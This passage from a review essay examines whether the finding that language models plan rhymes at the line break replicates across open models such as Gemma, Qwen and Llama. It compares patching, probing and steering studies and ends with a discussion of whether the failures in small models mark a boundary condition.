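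Only one of the 14 models does what Claude was reported to do, so the average of 7% and the standard deviation of 17 points don't describe any of them well. In several models, including the largest Qwen and Llama models, probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break even though the model didn't use that information there. Judging by decoding alone would therefore have made the replication look far more successful.

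In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui also traced the effect to five attention heads that carry rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that path redirected 57% of lines, while patching random sets of heads redirected none. The sample was small, with five pairs of poems, and rates at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, but steering vectors built from 1,000 prompts supported the same conclusion. The result also helps interpret Jacopin's null result, because it shows that this kind of patching can detect a rhyme at the line break when there is one.

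In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the average difference in activations between lines with different rhymes. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. They conclude that implicit planning is universal.

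Steering the last word of the first line can't by itself show that a model plans its rhymes. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would still use that word to choose it, so steering would change the rhyme anyway. In a second test, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model complete what remained. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the line predicted the rhyme. When the researchers had steered a line towards a new rhyme, its earlier words predicted the new rhyme about as well. This is good evidence that models prepare for the rhyme, though the preparation could begin quite late, since a model that wrote "in the" just before "night" would also do well on this test.

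Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical about rhymes, although Jacopin cites them as having reproduced rhyme planning. They studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their strongest evidence that planning grows with scale comes from a simpler task, writing "an" because the next word will be "accountant". In couplets, steering rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, which rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering. But the words in between did not seem to lead up to it. They traced the computation and found that the model retrieved the rhyme from the first line when it was near the end of the second.

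The two papers disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose its last word, so the steering could supply the rhyme regardless of the preceding words. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, which isolates the contribution of the second line's own words and is probably a more sensitive test.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no planning when a small model, Gemma 2 2B, completed the original carrot prompt. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," and features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. This result comes from a single poem, but it agrees with Jacopin's much larger experiments on the same model.

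Anthropic repeated the test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), using a system that translates activations into text and back. At the line break after "grab it", the system's description of the model's activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked roughly half the time. The study used a new tool on the same poem, and several of the researchers also worked on the original study, so it is weaker support than a replication by an independent team.

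| Study | Model | Effect of intervening at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected word ends the line in 70% of cases |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Works about half the time, in one poem |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B | New rhyme in 67% of lines |
| Maar and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | Pronounced |
| Ma and Rui | 13 others, up to 70 billion parameters | New rhyme in 0–7% of lines |
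| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | New rhyme in 0.9% of lines |

### Boundary condition or failed replication?

Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation, and gives model size as one possible boundary. If size is the boundary, models start to plan at the line break somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the much larger size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This is a fair verdict on the original paper. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs for one model. They suspect that similar mechanisms occur beyond their examples but say they can't guarantee it. They never claimed that the finding would hold in models with 2 billion parameters, so by Nosek and Errington's definition Jacopin ran a generalizability test. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

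A boundary condition is also a claim, and model size alone doesn't fit the results. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B don't use the line break, while Gemma 3 27B and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B do. Within the Gemma family, size does seem to matter. Patching the line break redirected no lines in Gemma 3 12B and 67% in the 27B version, and Gemma 2 shows a similar contrast between 2B and 9B. Gemma also treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one. That can't be the whole explanation either, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them. So far the finding has held in Claude and in large enough Gemma models, and nobody can yet say what these models have in common.

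The claim that language models in general plan rhymes at the line break has therefore failed, but the claim that some do has replicated in an open model, with a simpler method than the original. A model could also plan a rhyme without doing so at the line break, by storing the plan on the last word of the first line and using it from there. Jacopin's results at the line break don't rule that out, and Maar and colleagues' deletion test suggests that some preparation is common.

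To establish a boundary condition, somebody would have to propose a rule, based on size, architecture or training, that predicts which untested models will use the line break. If Ma and Rui's patching then confirmed most of those predictions, the failures in small models would fit a pattern that the theory covers. If the effect instead appeared in a few more models that the rule did not predict, researchers would have only isolated facts about individual models. Retraining one of the successful models from a new random start would also help, because nobody knows whether the five heads in Gemma 3 27B come from its training recipe or from chance.

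To interpret Jacopin's failure to find planned-word features, one could run the same feature search on Gemma 3 27B, where patching shows that the line break carries the rhyme. If the search found features there that redirect the line, its failure in the small models would be evidence about those models. If it found none, the search probably can't detect such plans, and the third claim would remain untested in small models.
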